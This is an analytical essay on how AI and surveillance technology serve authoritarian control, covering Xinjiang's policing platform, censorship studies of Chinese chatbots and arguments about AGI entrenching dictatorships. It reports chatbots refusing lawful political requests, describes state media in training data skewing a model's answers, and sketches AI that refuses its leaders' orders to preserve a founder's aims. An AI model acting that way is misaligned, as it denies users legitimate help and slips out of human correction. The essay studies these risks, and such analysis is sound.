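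Bugs account for only a small part of the harm, though. A leaked list from Aksu prefecture gives the reasons for more than 2,000 detentions. Officials cited terrorism or extremism in about 10% of cases, and accused none of those people of violence. They detained others for having a long beard, for repeatedly switching off a phone, or for being born after 1980. The software worked as intended when it flagged one woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, for receiving four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The researchers rang the number and reached her sister.

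Police also searched phones automatically. In Urumqi, the regional capital, residents had to install an app that compared their files with a police list of about 50,000 "violent and terrorist" items. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) counted nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones in nine months, with matches on about 1,400 phones. The group emphasises that 57% of the matching files were ordinary religious material, such as readings of the Quran. However, 12% of the flagged phones held such material, while 42% held something violent or gruesome. This suggests the search was less random than the 57% figure implies, but possessing a gruesome video is weak evidence of terrorism, and the list also included a documentary about the Tiananmen massacre.

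An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that every area had an arrest quota, and that officers filled it with drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours. The platform did not set these quotas, and rulers can set them without computers, as Stalin did for his secret police in 1937. The platform made it easier to find names, and it gave officers a reason for each arrest that looked objective.

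The Xinjiang platform did not save labour. Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers and built more than 7,000 police outposts, according to Kang, and the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit homes. In the cities covered by the protest study, police who bought AI later hired fewer officers, but in Xinjiang every alert led to another visit, so the system could grow only as fast as its staff. Xinjiang is better evidence that data makes control more effective than that it reduces the labour required. China loosened its controls on movement after 1979 because a market economy needs workers who can travel. Human Rights Watch argues that the platform brought back a Mao-era degree of control but varied the restrictions by person, confining some people to their home district while letting others go to work.

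Other parts of China may get similar systems. In 2020 the company that built the platform had a contract worth about $43 million for one in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region farther east with a large Muslim minority. Police could also replace many of the home visits with automatic collection, or use language models to read the messages they already intercept. The idea that such a system could predict who will rebel is still conjecture. Chinese officials credit their measures in Xinjiang with three years free of terrorist attacks, but a government that locks up hundreds of thousands of people would probably see fewer attacks no matter how it chose whom to detain.

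### American suppliers

Landasoft once sold i2, an IBM program for police analysis, to Chinese police under licence. It then released its own product, which a Landasoft project manager described in an email as "developed based on i2". Kang reports that this product powered IJOP. Human Rights Watch, relying on procurement notices, names a different supplier, a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC. Both accounts could be true if CETC built the platform and Landasoft supplied the analysis software, but nobody has shown how the parts fitted together. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of any sale of i2 to Xinjiang's police.

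The AP investigation goes well beyond Xinjiang. Its central finding is that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over 25 years. The reporters drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and company records, thousands of procurement documents and more than 100 interviews, and the series won a Pulitzer Prize for what the Pulitzer Prizes called an "astonishing global investigation". Among the findings were these:

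- In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the "Golden Shield", the national policing system. A Huadi blueprint gives one aim as "Consolidate Communist Party rule".
- In 2019 Dell promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" together with a Chinese surveillance firm.
- Until August 2025 the biotech company Thermo Fisher advertised DNA kits to Chinese police as suited to "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans".
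- Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies on AI cameras until American sanctions stopped them.

"Designed" describes IBM's work with Huadi better than it describes the other sales. Many of those were of databases, hard drives and chips that any large organisation buys, although several sellers advertised them to police with party slogans about "stability maintenance". IBM called its dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said any misuse today is outside its control. Most of the companies that replied said they had followed export law. Raj Bhala, a trade lawyer at the University of Kansas, said the conduct AP described falls in a legal "gray area", partly because the American ban on police equipment after the 1989 massacre doesn't account for newer or general-purpose technology.

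Victims have little chance of testing the matter in an American court. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the network company Cisco in 2011, alleging that it helped build the Golden Shield, which they said police used to find and torture believers. Cisco denies customising products for repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the company by six votes to three. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that the court held that judges cannot create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, an old law that foreign victims of abuse had relied on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, whose author had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, objects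 that the justices could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence.

This history counts against the claim that a democratic lead in technology restrains autocrats. The United States was far ahead in the 2000s, and its companies sold the technology to Chinese police. The same history is a fairly good argument for narrow export controls, or at least for earlier ones. Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Kang that China's own capability had been "close to zero". American sales slowed from 2019, but by then Chinese firms could build on the imported systems and replace some of them.

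### The social credit system

China's social credit system is separate from the Xinjiang platform, though Western accounts often mix them up. It is a loose collection of records and blacklists that the State Council set out to organise in 2014, and much of it concerns whether companies obey regulations. Contrary to those accounts, the state does not give every citizen a single national score that it adjusts for each purchase or opinion. Some cities have tried giving residents points, usually with small rewards. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often present as the government's score, is a commercial product of Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

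The part that affects individuals most is the Supreme People's Court's blacklist of people who have not complied with court judgments, typically by failing to pay a debt. People on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Courts that answer to the party can use the blacklist against critics, as happened to the journalist Liu Hu after he lost a defamation case. But it is separate from the system in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch checked nearly 200 identity numbers from the Aksu list against the court's blacklist and found only two matches.

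Xinjiang had something closer to the popular picture. Kang reports that administrators there often rated people on a 100-point scale and took off points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur. These were police risk ratings, and people with low ratings could be sent to a camp.

### DNA databases

China's police also collect DNA on a very large scale, and from people they don't suspect of anything. In Xinjiang the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. The total is unknown but probably in the millions, according to *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region from 2016–2022* (Dirks, 2022), a study for the Citizen Lab in Toronto. Officials have denied that "Physicals for All", a public health programme in Xinjiang, included DNA collection.

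For Tibet, Dirks gathered 100 public reports, nearly all from official social media accounts, and 44 of them contained numbers. From these he estimated that police took between 919,282 and 1,206,962 samples from June 2016 to July 2022, equal to between a quarter and a third of the population. In Dragyab county, which had 50,294 people, police had taken 25,055 samples by early 2017. Human Rights Watch (2022) found a report of police taking blood from kindergarten children in Lhasa, and concluded that people could not refuse.

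A third programme covers men in the rest of the country. *Genomic surveillance*, a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, estimates that since late 2017 the authorities have sought DNA samples from 35 to 70 million men, or 5–10% of China's male population. It estimates that the whole police database holds more than 100 million profiles, possibly as many as 140 million. A later ASPI article, *China's extensive use of genetic information sounds a warning*, found that more provinces had joined but the scale of collection had changed little.

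Such a small sample is enough because of how men inherit the Y chromosome. A police profile records how often short stretches of DNA repeat at a couple of dozen places, rather than the full genome, and the repeat counts differ from person to person. On most chromosomes, every child inherits a new mixture from two parents. The Y chromosome passes from father to son almost unchanged, so brothers, uncles and distant male cousins on the father's side have nearly the same Y-chromosome profile. Police therefore drew up family trees for men who share a surname and sampled a few men from each. If police sampled men at random, the chance of including at least one man from a paternal family with 30 living men would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, with a 5% sample, and 1 − 0.90³⁰, or 96%, with a 10% sample. Using family trees to choose whom to sample can raise these chances further.

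If police find an unknown man's DNA on a cigarette end, they can trace it to a family even though he never gave a sample. To work out which man in the family it was, they need ages, addresses and another test. The method does not work for women, who have no Y chromosome. The fuller samples from Xinjiang and Tibet can be used to trace women too, since ordinary DNA profiles can reveal parents, children and siblings of either sex. But DNA of any kind shows only who left a trace on an object or who is related to whom, not what people think or where they are now, and it is far slower than a camera.

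The evidence that police collect DNA is much stronger than the evidence that they use it against opponents. Dirks calls the Tibetan programme a form of social control because police sampled whole communities without a criminal investigation. That is a reasonable reading of the motive, but his sources don't describe what police did with the results. He also found no public record of Tibet's police using the blood samples that health workers take, although Chinese law lets the government use stored genetic material for national security.

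Some political uses would need no new science. Police could trace an anonymous letter or protest banner to a family by testing the DNA on it, and they already pressure the relatives of people they want to silence. Scientists can also infer ancestry from DNA. According to Human Rights Watch, a Yale geneticist who shared samples with a police researcher helped China's police ministry learn to identify Uyghurs this way. Chinese identity cards already state the holder's ethnicity, which limits what this ability adds. Other suggested uses, such as weapons that target an ethnic group or genetic tests for disloyalty, are speculation. Nobody has shown that China's police databases are used for these purposes, and the short DNA repeats in a police profile would be of little use for either.

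Politicians who list biotechnology beside AI as a tool of authoritarian control have a weak case so far. DNA gives Chinese police one more way to identify people, which they can already do with identity cards, phones and cameras.

### Police robots and drones

Police robots have attracted a lot of attention in China, but they do little beyond filming, greeting people and making announcements, with human officers close by. AnBot, a wheeled robot, began patrolling Shenzhen's airport in 2016 and carried an electric-shock device that a human operator had to trigger. During Shanghai's lockdown in 2022, drones and four-legged robots with loudspeakers told residents to stay indoors. A ball-shaped robot joined police patrols in Wenzhou in 2024, and humanoid robots walked beside officers in Shenzhen in 2025.

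Drones are more useful to police, because they can follow a crowd or a car from above and cost far less than a helicopter. Chinese firms have also tried to make drones that need less human control. In 2022 Nvidia posted that two Chinese surveillance companies, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train AI patrol drones and systems that recognise people by their walk, though Nvidia told Kang that these relationships have ended. A drone that follows a suspect through a city without a pilot would be a modest step beyond this. There seems to be no public record of a Chinese police robot or drone using force on a protester without a human decision.

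### Enforcers who cannot refuse

The larger claim about robots is that if they did the work of soldiers, a ruler could stay in power even when nearly everybody wanted him gone. Every dictatorship depends on soldiers and police to put down uprisings, and sometimes they disobey. Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines in 1986 after much of his army changed sides or refused to attack the crowds in Manila. Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in Romania in 1989 within days of the army turning against him. Soldiers may disobey because of conscience, relatives in the crowd or fear of a future trial, and none of these would stop a machine.

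A few refusals are not enough to stop a crackdown, as happened in China in 1989. That May, General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The party imprisoned him and found other commanders, and the massacre went ahead. Soldiers are more likely to refuse when they expect others to refuse too, so a ruler is in danger only when refusal spreads.

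Disobedience can also take quieter forms than mutiny. The Xinjiang official who described the quotas said that, after a time, officers rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields and closed the case once he said yes. The official put this down to conscience or tiredness. An automatic system would not have asked villagers for an explanation or excused them, which supports the claim that advanced technology could help authoritarian states entrench their rule.

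A state can also use software to discipline its human enforcers, without robots. The IJOP app logged officers' locations and scored their performance. Kang describes a young policeman in Xinjiang who had forced many people into the camps before the platform flagged him too. Dozens of colleagues and officials stood by in silence as police took him away. This form of the threat is documented, and it works by making each officer afraid to be the first to refuse.

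To remove the check altogether, robots would have to do most of what police do, including entering buildings, telling people apart and making arrests, for weeks at a time. Current humanoid robots run for only a few hours on a battery. A ruler who is willing to kill needs less than this, and armed drones are much closer to meeting that need than humanoids are. In Ukraine, some drones can already steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, though people still choose the targets and launch the drones.

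Somebody also has to charge, repair, arm and update the machines. If a crackdown took 10,000 police today and automation cut that to 300 operators, mechanics and programmers, the ruler could choose them carefully, pay them well and keep them far from the crowd. That would be a large change, and it is the most plausible form of the argument. But each of them would matter much more than a single policeman does now, and a few dozen could disable the whole force by walking out or sabotaging the software.

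The hardest problem is deciding who holds the command codes. A robot army that obeys whoever has the codes will obey a general or foreign hacker who steals them. The ruler could split the codes among several people so that none could stage a coup alone, but then any of them could refuse an order, which would again limit his power. If he kept the codes to himself, he would still have to trust the engineers who wrote the software, and his successors would have to get the codes from him before he died.

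## Chinese language models and the ruler's need for information

A ruler who wants to stay in power has to stop people organising against him and find out what they are angry about. Censorship helps with the first task but makes the second harder, because people who are afraid to complain in public also stop telling the government what is wrong. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, affect both tasks.

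Older forms of censorship act on what people write. When a platform deletes a post, other users may notice. A chatbot writes the text, so the company behind it can decide which subjects it discusses and which tasks it helps with, such as drafting a petition. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) points out that only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal, which makes this censorship harder to count.

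### What the rules require

The Chinese government issued rules for generative AI in the summer of 2023. Pan and Xu describe the main ones in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release.

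A technical standard in force since November 2025 sets numerical requirements for these duties. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, a company must submit 2,000 test questions. Its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits, and may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

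The 5% limit suggests the government wants useful chatbots as well as obedient ones. But companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse many ordinary questions about politics.

### Where companies apply control

Companies can begin by removing material from the training data, the text from which a model learns. During a government campaign in 2025, the Chinese firm Baichuan stopped using data sources that the regulator considered questionable. The data sets are too large for any company to remove everything, and a model may say something forbidden in reply to an innocent question. Developers therefore train the model further to refuse certain questions or give the official answer. Finally, they add filters, which are separate programs that check the question, the web search or the answer and can end the conversation.

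Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the filters on five Chinese chatbots. In March 2025 they wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, asked each chatbot all 240 versions five times, and read the traffic between the company's servers and the browser. The filters blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once on Baidu's chatbot, 117 on Kimi, 88 on DeepSeek, 62 on Qwen and 14 on Doubao. Doubao may have censored more than this suggests, because the study did not count refusals by the model itself.

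Filters worked consistently on questions but erratically on answers. In 349 cases a chatbot blocked its own answer to a question at least once, but it did so all five times in only 29 of them. When asked who leads China, Qwen wrote a plain answer naming Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content after the whole answer had reached the user's computer.

### Tests of refusal and distortion

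Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

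The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain most of it. ChatGLM refused to answer least often and was the only one of the four released before the 2023 rules, though its academic origins might instead explain its lower refusal rate. All the Chinese models in the test except DeepSeek date from 2023.

Liu and colleagues tested newer models using a better study design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, refused 86% of the English requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China. General caution cannot explain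 this difference, but American models also showed a smaller one, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to help organise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even among requests that supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 24% for opinion to 54% for organising. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors cared more about posts that could bring people together than about criticism. But the models refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, so they are less selective than the human censors in that research.

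A model's refusal rate depends heavily on the questions it is asked. DeepSeek refused under 3% of the time on a broad range of social issues in the summer of 2025, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

Counting refusals also misses much of the distortion. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories and looked for answers in which Chinese official positions displaced discussion of the country. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, such displacement occurred in 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin. The test is limited because CEIAS asked each question only once, used another AI model to score the answers, and reached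 the models through an intermediary that may change their behaviour.

| Test | What it counted | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablove and colleagues, DeepSeek | Questions the filters blocked | 35% | 38% |
| Ablove and colleagues, Qwen | Questions the filters blocked | 20% | 30% (simplified) |
| *Longitudinal Monitoring*, DeepSeek | Refusals on broad social issues | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, four models | Evasive answers without a refusal | 2% | 23% |
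| CEIAS, DeepSeek V3.2 | Answers displaced by official positions | 35% | 75% |
| CEIAS, Kimi K2.5 | Answers displaced by official positions | 41% | 83% |
| CEIAS, GLM-5 | Answers displaced by official positions | 8% | 62% |
| CEIAS, Qwen 3.5 | Answers displaced by official positions | about 14% | about 14% |

The language of the prompt affects evasion and propaganda more than outright blocking. Someone who tests a Chinese model in English and counts only refusals will therefore miss much of what Chinese users see.

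### Hosted services and downloaded models

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its R1 model (the numbers that training produced), so anyone can run it without DeepSeek's filters. Some of the censorship remains even then. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and American models accepted. R1 gave a stock answer praising China or its policies to 97% of these prompts and openly refused only 3%. It also skipped the step-by-step reasoning it normally writes before an answer.

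Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censored, so their collection cannot show how often R1 censors prompts. They think the censorship probably results from choices DeepSeek made during training or tuning.

DeepSeek also filters answers for customers who pay to connect their own software to its servers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of 646 sensitive topics, found that some questions produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Downloading the weights removes this filter, but these studies used different questions, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much censorship that removes.

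### Finding and removing posts

Chinese platforms also use AI to censor what people write. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), by the Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator Nathan Law, describes systems at WeChat, Weibo and Douyin that scan text, pictures and video and remove forbidden material within moments. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150, and one WeChat user reported that his private joke about immortality never reached the colleague he sent it to.

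Human reviewers still decide the doubtful cases because people keep inventing puns and code words that are new to the software. Law considers it unclear whether AI has cut the total cost of keeping order, and the argument that AI makes control cheap depends on that saving. Much of the software he describes is older and narrower than a chatbot. A language model should be better at catching a new pun because it can work out meaning from context, but no test of Chinese censors' current tools seems to be public.

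### The autocrat's information problem

If language models help a government silence people, they may also make it harder for that government to learn what people think. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could leave autocrats worse informed. Every government has to find out whether its policies work. Democratic leaders find out from elections, newspapers and opposition parties. Autocrats depend on statistics, petitions and secret polls, and their officials have reasons to make the figures look better than they are. When the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, the city's authorities kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over.

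A ruler can use software to read millions of posts instead of relying on such officials, but the software learns from what people are willing to say, and frightened people say little. Suppose that 400 of a town's 1,000 residents are angry about a plan to close the hospital. One in 20 of the angry residents dares to complain online, while half of the other 600 post something approving. A model that reads the posts finds 20 complaints and 300 approving messages, and it estimates discontent at 6% instead of 40%. Reading ten times as many posts from similar towns gives the same 6%. If censors delete half the complaints, the estimate falls to 3%. The government then closes the hospital, interprets the lack of complaints as consent, and uses the data to justify the next closure.

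The main evidence comes from the political scientist Eddie Yang. Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains that Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a real Chinese company's model for detecting sensitive content. Yang's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI censors became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. More data from China barely helped, but uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter did. Law adds that foreign data does not fully make up for the lost accuracy, partly because people inside China write differently.

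Yang's result is good evidence that repression spoils data, but it concerns a censor's ability to spot forbidden posts and doesn't show whether a ruler would misjudge public opinion. Today's language models are also trained on a great deal of uncensored text from outside China, which is the remedy that worked in Yang's test. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to label political requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled criticism that didn't involve organising people 95% of the time. CEIAS cites a study in which sensitive facts appeared in DeepSeek's internal reasoning but not in its answer. A government could presumably keep a version without the political tuning for its own analysts. That version could provide information about the Tiananmen massacre, but it would still lack any complaints that people had never written down.

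In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a related argument about predicting who will rebel. If ten people in a million are real threats, a system that is 99% accurate will find nearly all ten and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Better software reduces false alarms, but they always far outnumber real threats when those threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false alarms to waste police time and turn loyal people against the state. But false alarms restrain a ruler only if he cares about the people he wrongly punishes or fears their anger. In Xinjiang, the authorities accepted the errors and sent thousands of flagged people to camps in a single week.

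The best reply to Farrell and colleagues is that a modern state does not have to rely on what people say in public. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* argues that Chinese platforms give the authorities data on movements, friendships, spending and political preferences that users may never state openly. In the hospital example, the government could see residents searching for clinics in the next town or moving their savings.

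Chatbots could add to this, because people ask them things they would never post. Liu and colleagues argue that when a model refuses harmless criticism, the ruler loses useful information. But the question still reaches the company's servers when the model refuses to answer. Many Chinese services also require a Chinese phone number, which is tied to the owner's identity card. There seems to be no public evidence on whether officials study these questions, and people who suspect that they do will stop asking.

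A fair test would use phone, payment and chatbot records from many Chinese prefectures to predict either protests or the results of a truly anonymous survey there. The predictions should get worse after a crackdown if Farrell and colleagues are right, and stay about as good if surveillance solves the ruler's information problem. A second test is whether leaders who have such systems drop failing policies sooner. Outsiders can't run either test properly because Chinese companies and the state hold the records.

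The end of China's zero-Covid policy fits both views. In November 2022, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and within about two weeks the government had relaxed most of its restrictions. The leaders may not have known until then how angry people were, or they may have known for months and decided to tolerate the anger, in which case better information would have changed nothing.

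### Chinese models abroad

Developers around the world build products on Chinese open-weight models, and Pan and Xu warn that these developers may pass on the models' censorship without knowing it. The effect can extend beyond politics to code. CEIAS reports that the security company CrowdStrike found insecure code in about 19% of R1's programming answers, and that mentioning a sensitive subject such as Tibet raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%.

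How much control a developer can remove depends on where it is applied. Running the model on one's own computers removes the company's filters. Tuning takes more skill to undo, but outside groups have already changed R1's political behaviour without retraining it from scratch, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports similar success with a Qwen model, which then gave a balanced answer about how young Chinese people see their political system.

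The influence of training data is the hardest to remove. It also affects American models, so an American lead in AI would not by itself keep Chinese state media from influencing their answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that 3.1 million documents in a widely used open training set contained text matching Chinese state-coordinated news, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model, further on news scripted by the Chinese government. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial American models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, though ordinary differences between Chinese and English writing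 may account for some of that.

Users inside China have far less chance of escaping the censorship. The government blocks ChatGPT, and a company that removed the political tuning from its chatbot would probably fail the test required for public release.

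## The claim that advanced AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Cameras, police databases and censored chatbots can make control cheaper or more effective, but a government that has all of them can still fall. Some writers expect more advanced AI to change this. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the superintelligence that might follow it. They fear lock-in, or entrenchment so strong that a political order could last indefinitely.

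Lock-in is a very demanding standard. Hypothetically, a dictatorship with a 6% chance of falling each year would last about 17 years on average. If AI cut that risk to 1%, the average would rise to 100 years, which would be terrible for the people living there, but the regime would still have only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a total yearly risk of about 0.07%. A technology that removes four of the five main threats to a dictator therefore doesn't make his regime permanent if the fifth still carries even a 1% risk each year.

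### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, made a strong version of the claim in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined a dictator with superintelligence, under whom millions of robots would police the population, loyal AI would assess every citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detection would expose the disloyal. One leader could control the whole army and police force and program them never to disobey. No past dictatorship was permanent, he wrote, but superintelligence could eliminate "basically all historical threats" to a dictator's rule.

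Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition was, by his estimate, 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because automated researchers would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

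Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to the subject more cautiously. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy in the way he expected it to favour health, and he worried that it would improve propaganda and surveillance. His fuller account is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he asks readers to imagine 50 million AI workers, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, all serving one government. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, he argues, and people often have limits to how cruel they will be. He lists four tools that would weaken or remove those limits:

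- armed drones in numbers large enough to follow every citizen;
- surveillance that reads all electronic communication and infers opinions people never stated;
- personal AI companions that shape their users' beliefs over years;
- strategic advice good enough to coordinate all of this.

Amodei thinks China's Communist Party has the clearest path to such a system, but he writes that he isn't claiming these outcomes are certain or even likely.

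Both men have a financial interest in how governments respond. Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells AI, has a $200 million Pentagon contract and competes with the Chinese firms whose chip supply he wants to cut. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. But Anthropic has also turned away business by no longer serving firms anywhere that are majority-owned from China, according to its Senate testimony (Chhabra, 2025).

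### The entente strategy

In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build more powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its rivals' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI, such as medicine and economic growth, to a widening group of countries that agreed to support its efforts to promote democracy. The remaining rivals would become increasingly isolated until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. At best, Amodei wrote, the result would be an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

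Export controls on chips are the most concrete part of the plan. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most important factor the United States can control. Amodei argues that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the decisive period for AI will probably fall within those years. The plan therefore depends partly on AGI arriving soon. If it took 15 years, export controls might only give China time and a reason to build its own chip industry.

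Amodei compares the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. That precedent is mixed, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. AI is even harder to confine to one purpose, since a model that helps run a health service could also help run a police ministry.

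A bigger gap in the plan concerns people who already live under a dictatorship. Once the United States is clearly going to win, Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs, in exchange for rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology. This might prevent a war, but it would leave the Communist Party in charge at home, richer and with less to fear from abroad. Amodei wants the coalition to go further and limit how autocracies use AI against their own people. He recognises that if several powers each had strong AI and none could conquer the others, any autocrats among them would still be very hard to overthrow.

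So a dictator doesn't have to win the race to entrench himself at home. He needs AI good enough to run his police and army, even if it arrives five years after the American version. A democratic lead prevents this only if the leading countries use it to keep such AI from every dictatorship for as long as dictatorships exist. The fear of permanent dictatorship is a better argument for keeping the technology from dictators indefinitely than for developing it first, although keeping it from them is much harder.

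### What has ended dictatorships

Between 2000 and 2017, 44 authoritarian regimes fell. Protests unseated ten of them, and another 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests. Kling's *1984 finally has arrived* quotes these figures from the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright. China's rulers hold no multiparty elections for the top offices, so even without AI they have already ruled out the most common way these regimes lost power. The main remaining threats to such a government are succession, splits among insiders, disobedience, economic failure and defeat from outside.

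**Succession.** The economist Bryan Caplan gave succession the most weight in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), where he asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by luck. In draft excerpts on the blog Econlib (2005), he noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. He blames the collapse of communism on later rulers who lost their nerve, according to a reader's summary in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. Seeing a better life abroad can make rulers lose their nerve. A regime could hide the outside world from its future leaders, but it would then fall behind its rivals. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was anything that helped solve the succession problem.

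AGI might ease Caplan's dilemma, because a state whose machines did its research would have less need to send students and scientists abroad. It might also preserve the founder's aims after his death. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how this could work. Computers can store many copies of a detailed description of someone's goals and correct errors by comparing them, so the text need never decay. AI systems could then act on the description, check one another for drift and restore an earlier version of any system that changed. The paper concludes that an institution run this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, provided that nobody outside it was strong enough to interfere. It argues that this is technically feasible, not that it is likely.

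This idea conflicts with Aschenbrenner's army of perfectly obedient machines. An army that obeys whoever holds the top office would also obey a Chinese Gorbachev who ordered it to stand down. To bind his successors, a dictator would have to build AI that refuses orders from living leaders when they depart from his wishes, and then trust it not to refuse his own. He would also need the agreement of colleagues who expect to rule after him and have every reason to object.

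**Splits among insiders.** Since 1945 insiders have forced out more dictators than crowds have, usually in coups. Rulers keep insiders loyal with money and positions. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) pointed out that a ruler who automated oppression would save some of that money. But the few people who ran the machines could still plot against him, and using AI to watch them closely might help him more. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, surveillance works best when the state already knows whom it suspects.

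**Disobedience.** Events in Iran suggest how much a ruler still depends on human enforcers. The government had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. If the gunmen had refused to shoot, the government might well have fallen. Machines that cannot refuse would remove this danger, if a ruler could keep them running and the command codes safe. This is the most convincing item on the list, because such refusals have mattered in the past and the technology needed is a fairly direct extension of armed drones.

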